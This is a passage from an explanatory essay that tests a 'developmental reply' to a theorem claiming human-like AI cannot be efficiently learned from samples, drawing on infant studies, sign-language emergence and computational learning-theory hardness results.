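Esther Thelen, a developmental psychologist, looked for self-organisation in what infants do. A newborn held upright with her feet on a table makes stepping movements. She usually stops at about two months, and she walks only towards the end of her first year or later. The old explanation was that the maturing cortex suppresses a primitive reflex. Thelen doubted this because infants who had stopped stepping still kicked when they lay on their backs, with much the same joint movements and pattern of muscle activity as stepping.

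She suggested that their legs had become too heavy, since infants put on fat faster than muscle in these weeks. *Effects of Support Surface and Optic Flow on Step-Like Movements* (Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) summarises three experiments that her group published in 1984. In the first, infants who gained more weight between two and four weeks of age, overall and relative to their length, stepped less at four weeks. In the second, four-week-olds stepped less when the researchers added weight to their legs. In the third, infants stepped more when the researchers held them with their legs in water, which made the legs easier to lift. Earlier, *Effects of body build and arousal on newborn infant stepping* (Thelen, Fisher and colleagues, 1982) had reported that newborns stepped more when they were more aroused.

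Whether an infant steps therefore depends on her muscles, weight, arousal and what she is standing in. None of these contains a plan for stepping, and changing one of them can bring the movement back within minutes. The infants cannot have learned anything about how people walk from the water.

The details of Thelen's explanation have held up less well. Marianne Barbu-Roth and colleagues found in 2015 that two-month-olds stepped more when held in the air than when their feet touched a surface, although their legs weighed the same in both positions. Anderson and colleagues found the same difference in nine infants aged about eight months who could not yet crawl, but not in nine older infants who could. They suggest that the younger infants pushed down hard with both legs to support themselves and so could not lift either one. Their sample was small, and they excluded 15 of the 33 infants they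 tested, mostly for fussing or crying. If they are right, posture matters more and leg weight less than Thelen thought, but the infants were still not copying anyone.

Practice and upbringing also affect walking, but mainly when children start. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, note that the age at which infants reach many motor milestones varies by months, depending partly on how their caregivers handle them. Children blind from birth learn to walk without ever having seen anyone do it, though often later than sighted children.

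### Hearing the sounds of one language

Speech perception gives a different result. Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested whether infants from English-speaking homes could hear consonant differences that English doesn't use. Hindi distinguishes a "t" made with the tongue against the teeth from one made with it curled further back, while English uses only one "t". Thompson, an Interior Salish language of British Columbia, has two consonants that English speakers usually hear as the same "k".

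An infant sat on a parent's lap and heard a syllable over and over. When the syllable changed, a toy animal lit up and moved in a box to one side, and infants soon learned to turn their heads at the change. An infant passed if she responded correctly to eight changes out of ten. She counted as failing only if she missed this mark in 25 attempts and could still tell "ba" from "da" both before and afterwards, which ruled out boredom and wet nappies. These are the numbers who passed:

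| Age | Hindi contrast | Thompson contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All five adult Thompson speakers passed the test on the Thompson contrast, but only three of ten English-speaking adults did. By this measure, infants of six to eight months were better than most English-speaking adults at telling apart the sounds of a language they had never heard, but they had lost this advantage by their first birthday.

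These groups were small, and only about 60% of the oldest infants completed the procedure, compared with 85% of the younger ones. This was partly because the older infants preferred to try to get to the toy. Werker and Tees therefore followed six cooperative infants over time. All six passed on both contrasts at first, and none passed on either at 10 to 12 months. To check that the decline came from the language at home, they also looked for infants of the same age who were hearing Hindi or Thompson. They found five, of whom three would do the task, and all three passed on their own language's contrast.

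This comparison is the one that matters for the developmental reply, because it comes closest to a swap. In 2003, Kuhl and colleagues made the swap deliberately. They had Mandarin speakers play with and read to nine-month-old American infants in a dozen sessions, while a control group had similar sessions in English. Afterwards, the infants who had heard Mandarin could tell two Mandarin consonants apart better than the control group. Infants who got the same material from recordings gained nothing. Kuhl et al. (2003) connect this kind of change with infants' sensitivity to statistics. They say that by six months, infants recognise the sound categories of their language from how the sounds they hear are distributed.

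Later researchers have repeated the behavioural finding many times, though with exceptions. *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months* (2025) gives the usual timetable as about six months for vowels and about ten for consonants. *Speech Processing Development in Infants* (December 2025) recorded the brain's electrical responses to native and foreign consonants in the same infants at about 3, 6 and 12 months. If experience tunes the brain to one language, the two sets of responses should become more different with age, but they developed largely in parallel. Only one of 14 statistical tests for a difference in their development was significant, and only barely (p = 0.046). With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will be significant by luck alone.

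The simplest way to reconcile this with the head-turning results is that infants still register foreign contrasts in some form but stop treating them as differences that matter. This would fit with Polka et al. (2008), who describe how researchers at first interpreted Werker's findings as the "loss" of a perceptual function. The change would then be smaller than it first appeared, but it would still be towards the usage of the people around the child.

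A defender is right that infants need relatively little from experience here. The six-month-olds could already hear the contrasts, so no speaker of Hindi or Thompson had to provide them, and experience only selects from this existing repertoire. But the selection still matches a standard outside the child, the language spoken at home. A baby from the same maternity ward who goes home to a Hindi-speaking family will end up with a different set of contrasts.

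### Words, letters and numbers

Growth can supply much less of a child's vocabulary. Nothing about a dog makes "dog" a better name for it than "hond" or "chien", so a child can learn the word only from people who use it. By age two, a child learning English typically says a few hundred words, and an adult knows tens of thousands. Almost all of these words are arbitrary pairings of sound and meaning that speakers share with their community.

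International adoption can replace the language a child hears and copies. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults who had been born in Korea and adopted into French-speaking families between the ages of three and eight. They spoke French like natives but recognised Korean no better than French people who had never been exposed to it. Brain scans showed no sign that they processed Korean differently from other unfamiliar languages.

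Children may not experience any of this as copying. Zettersten and colleagues argue that infants rarely set out to learn words but want to communicate, which would explain why so many early words belong to social routines, such as "bye-bye" and "uh-oh". At two to five months, infants already make sounds to get a response from adults, and those responses help the infants' sounds mature. But adults' responses depend on whether they understand, so a child who wants to be understood has a reason to move towards her listeners' language. The result has to meet a standard similar to Dr. Ingenia's, even though the child has a different aim.

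Reading is a still clearer case. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people who have ever lived could not read, so a growth programme for reading has had no time to evolve. In some respects, growth even makes reading harder to learn. The visual system treats mirror images as the same object, which is useful because a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points. But a child who does this with letters confuses "b" with "d", and she has to learn to tell them apart only because her community decided that they are different letters.

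The difficulty of learning to read also depends on the spelling system a community has adopted. In a 2003 study, Philip Seymour and colleagues tested children in more than a dozen European countries near the end of their first school year. Finnish children read 98% of familiar words correctly, while Scottish children, who were learning to read English, read 34%. The Scottish children were younger, which accounts for some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from spelling, since letters correspond to sounds much more consistently in Finnish than in English.

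Learning exact numbers also appears to require a target to copy. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed. They had jobs, handled money and used their fingers to communicate about quantities. But for sets of more than three things, they often held up the wrong number of fingers, though usually close to the right one. Living in a society that uses exact numbers had not been enough for them to learn the skill. They seem to have lacked a memorised list of number words, which most children learn from other people long before they understand what it is for.

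### Vision after birth

Some abilities begin to develop without experience but later depend on it. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for the first months of life. When they reopened the eye, few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens could barely see with it. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had almost no effect. The limited time during which an ability depends on experience in this way is called a critical period.

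This result alone fits the turtle's nest at least as well as copying. The kittens needed input from both eyes to keep connections that had already begun to form, and the input may have mattered only because it was there. Electrical activity matters in the same way before vision starts. Miller et al. (1999) note that blocking all retinal activity when inputs from the two eyes normally separate in the cortex prevents the separation.

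Experiments that changed what young animals saw suggest that the content of experience has some influence as well. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day inside a cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. Afterwards most cells in the kittens' visual cortex responded best to angles close to those they had seen. Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating this, and they disagreed about whether cells had changed which angles they responded to or whether those tuned to unseen angles had stopped responding.

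If the stripes did shape the cells, the cells came to match the animal's visual world, not anyone's behaviour. A defender can accept this, because the theorem is about matching human behaviour. A critic can reply that the brain is still fitting itself to data. So tuning of this kind supports the claim that children do not copy people, but not the broader claim that they grow instead of learning.

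### Languages that children made

The most interesting evidence concerns grammar. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some grow up without access to any sign language. These children often invent gestures, known as homesign, to communicate with their families. In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children strung gestures together in a consistent order, for example putting the gesture for the thing acted on before the gesture for the action. The children's systems resembled one another more than they resembled their own mothers' gestures, even though the mothers in the two countries gestured differently.

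The children had different models in the two countries but did not follow them. By the test used here, the ordering is therefore a good candidate for structure that grows without a target. But the evidence is limited because there were only eight children, their parents did respond to their gestures, and homesign is a modest system compared with a full language.

Deaf children in Nicaragua went much further and created a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the late 1970s, deaf people there had little contact with one another. Then a new school in Managua brought dozens of deaf children together. Its teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, mostly without success. The children pooled their homesigns, and each new group of young pupils learned from the older ones.

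In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek tested 30 users of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Ten had joined the signing community in its early years, ten somewhat later and ten later still. The researchers asked each to describe a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear told the story in Spanish, and they usually made a single gesture that showed both the wobble and the descent. The oldest group of signers often did the same, but the younger signers mostly used one sign for the wobble and another for the descent. Languages everywhere typically split events into parts that can be recombined, but this was much rarer in the signing that the younger signers had seen as children.

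The children changed the older signers' mixture, and their version became the new standard. A learner that only approximated its data would have reproduced the mixture. The children's version is the clearest real example of the earlier point that whatever healthy children come to do becomes part of what people do.

Critics reply that the younger signers took most of their vocabulary from the older ones, and may have split events up because they had a bias towards regular, reusable parts. A learner with a strong inductive bias also departs from its data. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport described Simon, a deaf boy whose parents had learned American Sign Language late and used parts of its grammar inconsistently. He clearly learned the language from them, since they were almost his only models, yet by the age of seven he used those parts more consistently than they did. Researchers disagree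 about whether the bias behind such improvements is specific to language, as Chomsky would expect, or comes from more general limits on memory and learning.

### Which abilities fit the reply

| Ability | What the evidence indicates | Does it fit the developmental reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic layout of the brain | Forms in mice without neurotransmitter release | Yes |
| Early orientation-selective cells | Present in macaques at birth; can form from random activity | Yes |
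| Stepping and walking | Depend on body, posture and practice; need no examples | Yes |
| Fine tuning of vision | Needs experience, and may match what the animal sees | Disputed; no human behaviour to copy |
| Speech sounds | Infants begin with a wide repertoire and narrow it to local usage | Mostly no |
| Vocabulary, reading, exact number | Follow the community's conventions | No |
| Grammar | Some order appears without a model; the grammar of Dutch or Hindi does not | Disputed |

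The abilities that best fit the reply matter least to the theorem. A large share of what people do, and so of the target distribution, is talking, reading, counting and following local customs. Orientation-selective cells never appear in such data, and newborns' stepping appears only briefly. A defender of the reply can reasonably say that nobody teaches a child to have a human brain, or shows her how to put one gesture after another. But she does have a target to copy for the particular words and customs she shares with her neighbours.

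## Is a growing child still a learner in the proof's sense?

The developmental reply treats growing and learning as alternatives, even if a real child does some of each. A critic can object that growth is just learning described in biological terms, since a child starts in one state and ends in another that depends on what happened to her.

### Development as a function of experience

Let x_0 be the complete physical state of a newborn, let e_t be everything that reaches her from outside at moment t, and let U be whatever rule turns one state into the next:

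x_(t+1) = U(x_t, e_t).

The rule covers cell division, synaptic pruning and puberty, as well as learning that dogs bark. Chance events inside the body can count as part of e. Applying the rule repeatedly for twenty years produces an adult whose state depends only on her starting state and her history, the sequence e_0, e_1, e_2 and so on. For a given newborn, development is therefore a map from histories to competences.

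The same newborn will grow up speaking Japanese if a family in Tokyo raises her, and probably English if a family in Toronto does. She starts in the same state and develops by the same rule, so this large difference has to come from her history. Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that learning English means storing about 12.5 million bits, or roughly 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of this is word meanings, and only about 700 bits are syntax. The figures are rough, but a growth programme that is the same in Tokyo and Toronto could not supply the words of either language.

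The critic needs more than a map from histories to outcomes, because a turtle's nest and an iron gate rusting in the rain also provide one. Very broad definitions of learning likewise include too much. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, takes learning in general to be any computational process that uses input data to improve performance, and he points out that a word processor then learns whenever it changes the font on request. A better test is how much of the history one can recover from the outcome. A hatchling's sex reveals only whether its nest was warm or cool, while a few minutes of an adult's speech can reveal her language, her region and something about her schooling. She has stored the content of her experience and can use it in new situations, which most people would call learning regardless of the cellular processes involved.

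It doesn't follow that she learned from labelled examples, as Dr. Ingenia does. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that this kind of learning does not happen in nature. Rothschild answers that the labels need not come from a teacher. A child who expects one sound and hears another has received a correction. But he warns that one can recast almost any learning problem in this form, so the possibility of doing so shows little. The critic therefore can't settle the matter by describing a childhood as a list of situations and behaviours, because the list would also have to contain what actually changed the child.

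### What "any means or methods" allows

The critic next connects the map with AI-by-Learning. Since van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use "any means or methods", she could choose a method that grows. It might start with a tiny program, add parts as samples arrive, remove the useless ones and stop when the result works. If this method reached the pass mark in polynomial time for every distribution the theorem covers, it would refute the theorem just as a conventional algorithm would. The procedure in the proof gives the learner samples and tests the resulting program, regardless of how the learner produced it.

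In its account of cognitive science, the paper that presents the proof distinguishes a capacity, which it describes as a problem to solve, from the algorithm that solves it and the physical system that runs the algorithm. For example, there are many sorting algorithms, and brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could carry them out. Growing new connections instead of adjusting old ones changes the algorithm or the physical system, but the theorem is about the problem. Anyone who accepts this framework therefore cannot say that growth escapes the theorem because it is a different mechanism.

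The proof covers only learners that a computer can run in polynomial time, given nothing but samples and a size limit. Taken literally, "any means or methods" would also let Dr. Ingenia adopt a baby, since raising a child fairly reliably produces human-like behaviour. But a method that needs anything more than the proof allows, such as a newborn or an adult who answers questions, solves a different problem, and the theorem does not establish whether that problem is hard.

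The defender can now appeal only to differences between the child and the proof's learner in input, aim and standard of success. A different aim matters only if it changes the child's input or what counts as success. It sometimes changes the input, since a baby who babbles to get an answer hears things she would not otherwise have heard. A different standard of success doesn't help the defender with vocabulary, because a child's words have to match her community's. For vocabulary, the developmental reply therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that a child's input is richer than random samples of behaviour.

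### Can a learner make its task easier by growing?

A defender can still argue that growth changes the mathematical problem. Some proofs that learning is hard assume that the learner's structure stays fixed, but the structure of a child's brain changes as the child grows.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published the best-known proof of this kind in 1988. Their network has n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network label every example in a given list of labelled examples correctly. Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, even though the network has only three units. For a single unit, linear programming can answer the same question in polynomial time.

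The learner in this proof can change the weights but cannot add a fourth unit. In 1989, Eric Baum considered a learner that is free to add units as it builds its network, and concluded that it can learn in polynomial time whatever any algorithm can learn in polynomial time. Suppose an algorithm learns a class of rules in polynomial time and outputs an efficient program. That program can be rewritten as a logic circuit of polynomial size, and threshold units can act as logic gates. The learner can therefore run the algorithm and then build the matching circuit.

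His result removes the handicap of a fixed structure, but it gives a growing network no advantage over the best algorithm of another kind. The Ingenia theorem covers every algorithm, so if it is correct, a program that grows faces the same limit as one that doesn't.

Real constructive learners, which add structure as they learn, are less contrived than Baum's. In cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1990, the network begins without hidden units. It adjusts its weights until its errors stop shrinking, then adds a hidden unit whose activity follows the remaining errors as closely as possible. It freezes the new unit's incoming weights and resumes adjusting the others. Thomas Shultz and others have used this method to model how children come to understand balance scales and Piaget's tasks with liquids.

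Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski applied the idea to the brain in a 1997 article they called a constructivist manifesto. They reviewed evidence that the branches and connections of nerve cells in the cortex become more elaborate during childhood, guided partly by the cells' own activity. In their view, the environment helps build the structures a child uses to represent it, so she doesn't need to be born with a set of possible ideas that includes all her adult ones.

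They also made a statistical argument. A small network cannot represent complicated rules, while a large one can represent so many that finding the right one takes a lot of data. A network that starts small and grows only when it has to may avoid both problems. This is a good reason to expect that growth can reduce the data needed for some tasks, but it doesn't show that growth can make an intractable problem tractable.

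Quartz and Sejnowski made their proposal partly to answer Fodor's argument that children cannot construct new concepts. They could agree with him that a child does not gain new powers of representation by testing hypotheses, because on their account she gains them by growing tissue. But Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, see a close resemblance between such gains and the scaling of language models, where engineers add computing resources and the system can then handle more complex patterns. If the resemblance holds, growth in capacity does little to distinguish children from machines.

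Several scientists who commented on the manifesto disputed its biology. Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Stanislas Dehaene defended the rival view that the brain produces too many connections and experience selects among them. A 1989 experiment supports them on one point. Jean-Pierre Bourgeois, Pawel Jastreboff and Pasko Rakic delivered rhesus monkeys three weeks early, giving them extra weeks of vision, and then counted synapses in their visual cortex. The number of synapses rose on a timetable set by conception, not birth, although the extra experience did change the synapses' size, type and distribution.

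The evidence on whether growth helps an artificial learner is also mixed. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman reported that a network failed to learn a small artificial language containing complex sentences if it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded if its memory began short and lengthened during training. In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no such benefit in similar tasks. Networks trained on the full language from the beginning usually did at least as well, and the advantage of starting with simple input shrank as the language was made more like English.

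### When a different kind of answer is easier to find

Changing the form of the answer can make a much bigger difference than this. A three-term DNF is a rule that is satisfied when all the conditions on at least one of three lists hold. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner must also express its answer as three lists.

The proof can use the problem of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour, which is NP-hard. Each node has a variable and a string labelled "yes", with 0 for that node and 1 for all the others. Each link has a string labelled "no", with 0 for the two nodes it joins and 1 for the others. If a colouring exists, three lists fit these examples. The red list requires a 1 for every node that is not red, and the blue and green lists work the same way. A red node's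 string passes the red list because its only 0 is in a place the list doesn't check. A link's string fails all three lists because its two nodes have different colours, so every list checks at least one of them. Conversely, any three lists that fit the examples give a colouring. Finding the lists is therefore as hard as finding the colouring.

The same rule has another form. "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)" is true exactly when eight shorter clauses are all true, each made by taking one condition from each list: "a or c or e", "a or c or f" and so on. This is a 3-CNF, and a learner that may answer in this form has an easy task:

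1. With n variables there are 2n possible conditions, because a rule can require each variable to be either 1 or 0. That makes at most (2n)^3 clauses. For n = 10 the limit is 8,000, and without duplicates and clauses that are always true, only 1,160 remain.
2. Begin with a rule that requires every one of these clauses.
3. Whenever an example labelled "yes" makes a clause false, delete that clause.

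The learner never deletes a clause that belongs to the true rule, so it never outputs yes when the right answer is no. With enough examples, it will rarely output no when the right answer is yes. At n = 10 the method is of little use, because there are only 1,024 possible strings and a learner could memorise them all. At n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings but at most 8 million clauses.

The learner's answer can be much longer in this form, since three lists of ten conditions can become 1,000 clauses. The learner also hasn't solved the colouring problem, because a 3-CNF that fits the examples always exists, whether or not the network has a colouring. One such 3-CNF requires, for each link, that at least one of its two nodes has a 1. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) that most NP-hardness proofs for learning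 have this weakness. The proofs show that it is hard to tell whether a rule of a certain form fits the data, but a learner that can answer in another form may not need to know.

Other hardness results cannot be avoided this way. Kearns and Valiant's proof, which concerns finite-state machines and several other classes of rules, relies on public-key codes, which let anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key read it. Anyone can therefore produce unlimited examples by choosing a bit, encrypting it, and recording the coded string with the bit. With the key, a short, fast program can label these strings correctly. If a learner could find any efficient program that labelled new strings noticeably better than guessing, it would have broken the code. The argument still applies if the learner adds units, prunes them or switches to another representation, because a code-breaker can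 use the program without understanding it.

Until recently, such results depended on cryptography or on assumptions about problems that are hard on average. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) report the first results based on NP-hardness that apply to free-form learners. They construct classes of rules that a learner with unlimited time could master from very few examples, while a fast learner needs many more. If problems in NP require exponential time, they can make the number of examples a fast learner needs grow like any chosen power of n. A fast learner with enough data still succeeds, so this hardness is weaker than the kind claimed in the Ingenia theorem. It may matter more for children, who have less data than machines.

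### The size limit K

Hirahara places his result between these two kinds. The learner may answer with any sort of program, so rewriting a rule in another form does not help by itself. But the program has to be short, and the proof of the Ingenia theorem carries this limit over as K. A constructive learner keeps adding parts until its program works, so how much the theorem limits such a learner depends on how far past K the program may grow.

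Hirahara's hard examples show why program length matters. Each example hides a secret bit, split into pieces that are each encrypted with their own long random key. Certain combinations of pieces are enough to reveal the bit, so a program that contains the keys for one of them can always recover the bit. A short program can do this if one of those combinations is small. Otherwise it can't hold enough keys and does no better than chance. Deciding whether such a small combination exists is NP-hard.

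Suppose there are 100 pieces, each with a 1,000-bit key, and some set of ten pieces is sufficient. A program with those ten keys is about 10,000 bits long. One with all 100 keys is about 100,000 bits long, but it works without anyone having to find a small sufficient set. This is why Gaussian elimination is enough when the learner may use about as many bits as the input contains.

Programs may exceed Hirahara's limit by a factor of n^ε, where ε is 1/(log log n)^O(1). This factor eventually exceeds any power of log n but remains below any fixed power of n. The proof does not specify the constant that O(1) stands for. If it were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the factor would be about 25 for a million-bit input. A learner would then gain nothing from using a program 25 times too long, but these examples would not be hard for a learner that could use slightly more than a million bits.

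He mentions an older result about circuits in which the escape is much easier. The problem there amounts to finding the fewest ingredients that could explain a series of upset stomachs, so that every bad meal contains at least one of them. This is NP-hard, but repeatedly picking the ingredient that appears in the most unexplained meals gives a set at most a logarithmic factor larger than the smallest. A constructive learner does something close to this when it adds a unit to deal with its remaining errors.

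| Source of the hardness | What the learner has to find | Does a larger answer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest's network | Weights for three fixed units | The proof does not cover larger networks |
| Three-term DNF | Three lists of conditions | Yes, with a 3-CNF of at most (2n)^3 clauses |
| Smallest circuit | A circuit of minimum size | Yes, if it may be larger by a logarithmic factor |
| Hirahara's theorem | Any program below a size limit | Not within a factor of n^ε, but yes at about n bits |
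| Kearns and Valiant's codes | Any efficient program | No |

Even if Dr. Ingenia has more space, the formal problem remains hard, because for any space limit K there are distributions whose shortest good program only just fits. But for a distribution she already has, more space can make a hard task easy by allowing longer programs, which may be easier to find. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that finding a nearly shortest program is hard.

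Nothing suggests that a child needs a nearly shortest program. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second to the brain. At that rate, an hour of seeing with one eye is about 3.6 × 10^10 bits. An adult's cortex has roughly 10^14 synapses, which could hold nearly 3,000 times as much even at one bit each. If a "situation" is an hour of sight, a brain has far more room than the learner has in Hirahara's examples. The theorem is about what happens as n grows, so this comparison does not refute it, and nobody knows how much of a brain is available for storing anything like a program. Still, the size of a child's brain gives no reason to think she faces the tight limit on which the proof depends.

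There are two ways to extend the result to learners allowed larger programs. One is to raise Hirahara's factor. He shows that reaching 1.01n would settle a major open question, because it would imply that if problems in NP are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average. This would require new examples, since Gaussian elimination solves the current ones at factors well below that. The other way is to assume that secure codes exist. Learning would then be intractable even without a limit like K, so letting the program grow would not help. Van Rooij and colleagues chose the weaker assumption, so their proof depends on K.

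### Do infants pre-train?

Some researchers take the comparison between babies and machine learners quite literally. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024), Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet suggest that a human baby's long period of helplessness is useful because it gives the baby time to learn. The usual explanation is that babies' brains are immature, but they argue that brain imaging and comparisons with other species show a newborn's sensory systems to be fairly mature.

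Cusack and his co-authors compare babies to a foundation model, a large network that engineers first train on broad data and later adapt to particular tasks. In the first stage, called pre-training, the network typically learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. The researchers think babies likewise spend their first months finding patterns in what they see and hear, before these patterns guide much of what they do. Later skills then come more quickly because they can build on this stage.

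Zettersten and colleagues agree that babies learn from statistical patterns, but deny that this learning comes before action. They point out that fetuses learn how their movements relate to what they feel, and that within weeks of birth babies learn from rewards and cry with a purpose. At three months, a baby's own experience of acting changes what she expects other people to do, and by three or four months language begins to affect how she groups the things she sees. Newborns also do more for themselves than "helpless" suggests. When a baby turns towards a touch on her cheek and starts to suck, she gets milk and strengthens the bond with her mother.

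They also draw a test from the theory. If a long passive stage makes later learning more efficient, babies who start moving early should learn less efficiently later. But babies who walk early also tend to talk early. This is only weak evidence against the theory of Cusack and his co-authors, because some babies may simply develop faster in every respect, and walking also gives a baby new things to see and talk about. The evidence that babies act on their surroundings from the start is a more serious problem for a strict sequence of stages.

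The two sides disagree about whether a baby takes in whatever reaches her or helps to choose it, but neither says that babies grow instead of learning. The developmental reply needs a baby's input to differ from Dr. Ingenia's. If Zettersten and colleagues are right that she helps to choose it, it differs from birth. Even if Cusack and colleagues are right, most of what she takes in during her first months is light, sound and touch. She may be pre-training on the world in general, but only some of her data are samples of what people do.

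## Would a child who did learn from samples refute the proof?

The Ingenia theorem would still hold even if the developmental reply failed and children acquired human cognition by approximating samples of human behaviour, as Dr. Ingenia wants her programs to. The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every samplable distribution, while a child has to succeed only in the kinds of surroundings where children grow up.

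According to the theorem, every efficient method fails on some distribution, but that distribution may differ from method to method. It doesn't follow that any single distribution defeats every efficient method, let alone that human behaviour does. Children who learned from samples would therefore be consistent with the theorem, and would show that some efficient method can learn human behaviour.

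### A method with the answer built in

No single distribution can be hard in the sense that complexity theorists use. Let D be the behaviour of the people in one particular town. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm generates D, so suppose a program for it fits within the limit K. A learning method that ignores its samples and prints that program is fast and always passes. Nobody knows how to write this method down, but it exists, and the theorem is about whether an efficient method exists.

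Longer situations make no difference by themselves, because if one program covers situations of every length, the same method prints that program every time.

Ordinary chess also has only finitely many positions, so a table with the best move for each one exists, and a program could look moves up in it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein therefore had to consider boards of n by n squares when they proved in 1981 that perfect play takes exponential time.

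A learning task can be easy even when the list of possible distributions is long. People speak about 7,000 languages. A method with a built-in program for each language could score all 7,000 programs on some samples and keep the best. This takes 7,000 times as long as scoring one program, but a constant factor does not turn polynomial time into exponential time. A task can be hard only if the number of possible answers keeps growing with n, until no fast method can store them all or try them one by one.

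### What would a family of human environments contain?

A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would therefore need an unlimited family of human environments, and nobody has defined one. One candidate is a family of communities that differ in vocabulary. Each community has n words for the same n meanings, and any word can go with any meaning. This allows about 3.6 million possible dictionaries with 10 words and about 2.4 × 10^18 with 20.

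This family is far too large for a method to store, but it is easy to learn because the learner can write down what each word means when she first meets it. If all words were equally common, learning 20,000 of them would take about 210,000 random examples on average. A huge number of possible answers is therefore necessary for hardness but not sufficient. The learner must also be unable to work out the answer piece by piece from the examples.

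Real human environments may be easy for children in particular. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages adapt to the brains that learn them. Each generation learns its language from the one before, so forms that children find hard to learn tend to disappear. If Christiansen and Chater are right, today's languages are far from a random selection of what a computer could generate.

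### Two towns

Two imaginary towns illustrate the difference between an easy family and a hard one. In both, people look at tiny grey pictures and answer 0 or 1. Each picture has 16 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, so it takes up 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pictures.

In the first town, people answer 1 if the picture's average brightness reaches a threshold set by local custom. In the second town, people share a secret 128-bit key. They use it to encrypt the picture with a standard cipher, such as AES, and answer with the first bit of the result.

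Both towns produce samplable distributions. A program can use random bits as a picture and then compute the townspeople's answer. This is quick in either town because the program for the second town contains the key.

A newcomer to the first town needs to remember only the brightest picture people answered with 0 and the darkest one they answered with 1. If she puts the threshold somewhere between them, she can be wrong only about pictures whose brightness falls in that gap. After m random pictures, the gap contains about 2/m of all pictures on average, so after 1,000 pictures she is wrong about at most roughly 0.2% of pictures on average.

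A newcomer to the second town does not have this advantage. Cryptographers design ciphers like AES to behave like a pseudorandom function family, which is a set of functions, one for each key, that are quick to compute with the key but that nobody without it can efficiently distinguish from random answers. No method can predict random answers noticeably more than half the time, so a fast method that did this with the town's answers would break the cipher, much as it would break the codes in Kearns and Valiant's proof. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, trace this link between ciphers and learning to Leslie Valiant's founding 1984 work on learning theory.

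Brute force does not help her either. A billion memorised pictures cover about 3 in 10^30 of the possibilities, and trying every key at a billion keys a second would take about 10^22 years. Yet a short program that always gives the right answer does exist. It consists of the cipher and the key. (AES has a fixed size, so strictly speaking the argument needs a series of ciphers with longer and longer keys. Nobody has proved that any such series is secure, though most cryptographers believe that some are.)

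For any one key, a method with that key built in would succeed immediately. It would fail in a town where people use a different key. The task is hard only because one method has to work for every key.

A child growing up in the first town could easily learn its custom by watching. In the second town, watching people's answers would teach her nothing about the next picture, however good children are at learning. She would have to discover the key. If every real human environment resembles the first town, children can learn from samples in all of them without contradicting the theorem.

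### The two meanings of D

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion about human behaviour in particular. Guerzhoy argues that they can do so only because their paper uses the letter D in two senses. In the informal argument, D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in different situations. In the proof, the learner receives samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance device, and D stands for whatever distribution the device has. A learner might do very well on human behaviour but fail on the device, and so be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance.

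If D means any samplable distribution, Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can go through. But then "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem, which is the general one of learning an efficient function from examples. Theorists have known in outline since Valiant's work that some efficient functions are not learnable. If D means human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the problem. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess, so one can rule out many distributions before seeing any data.

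To show that the difference matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to sort such photographs into a thousand categories, and its first guess was right about 60% of the time. The mathematics of the proof doesn't change if D stands for photographs and their labels, so by the same reasoning this task should be intractable. Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal definition doesn't capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, or the proof has a flaw, or someone solved ImageNet even though it is intractable.

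A defender might choose the last option, because image classifiers still make mistakes no person would make, and van Rooij and colleagues say AI systems fail under severe testing. But the researchers' own pass mark is only slightly above blind guessing, which would label one photograph in a thousand correctly. The 2012 network was right about 600 times as often.

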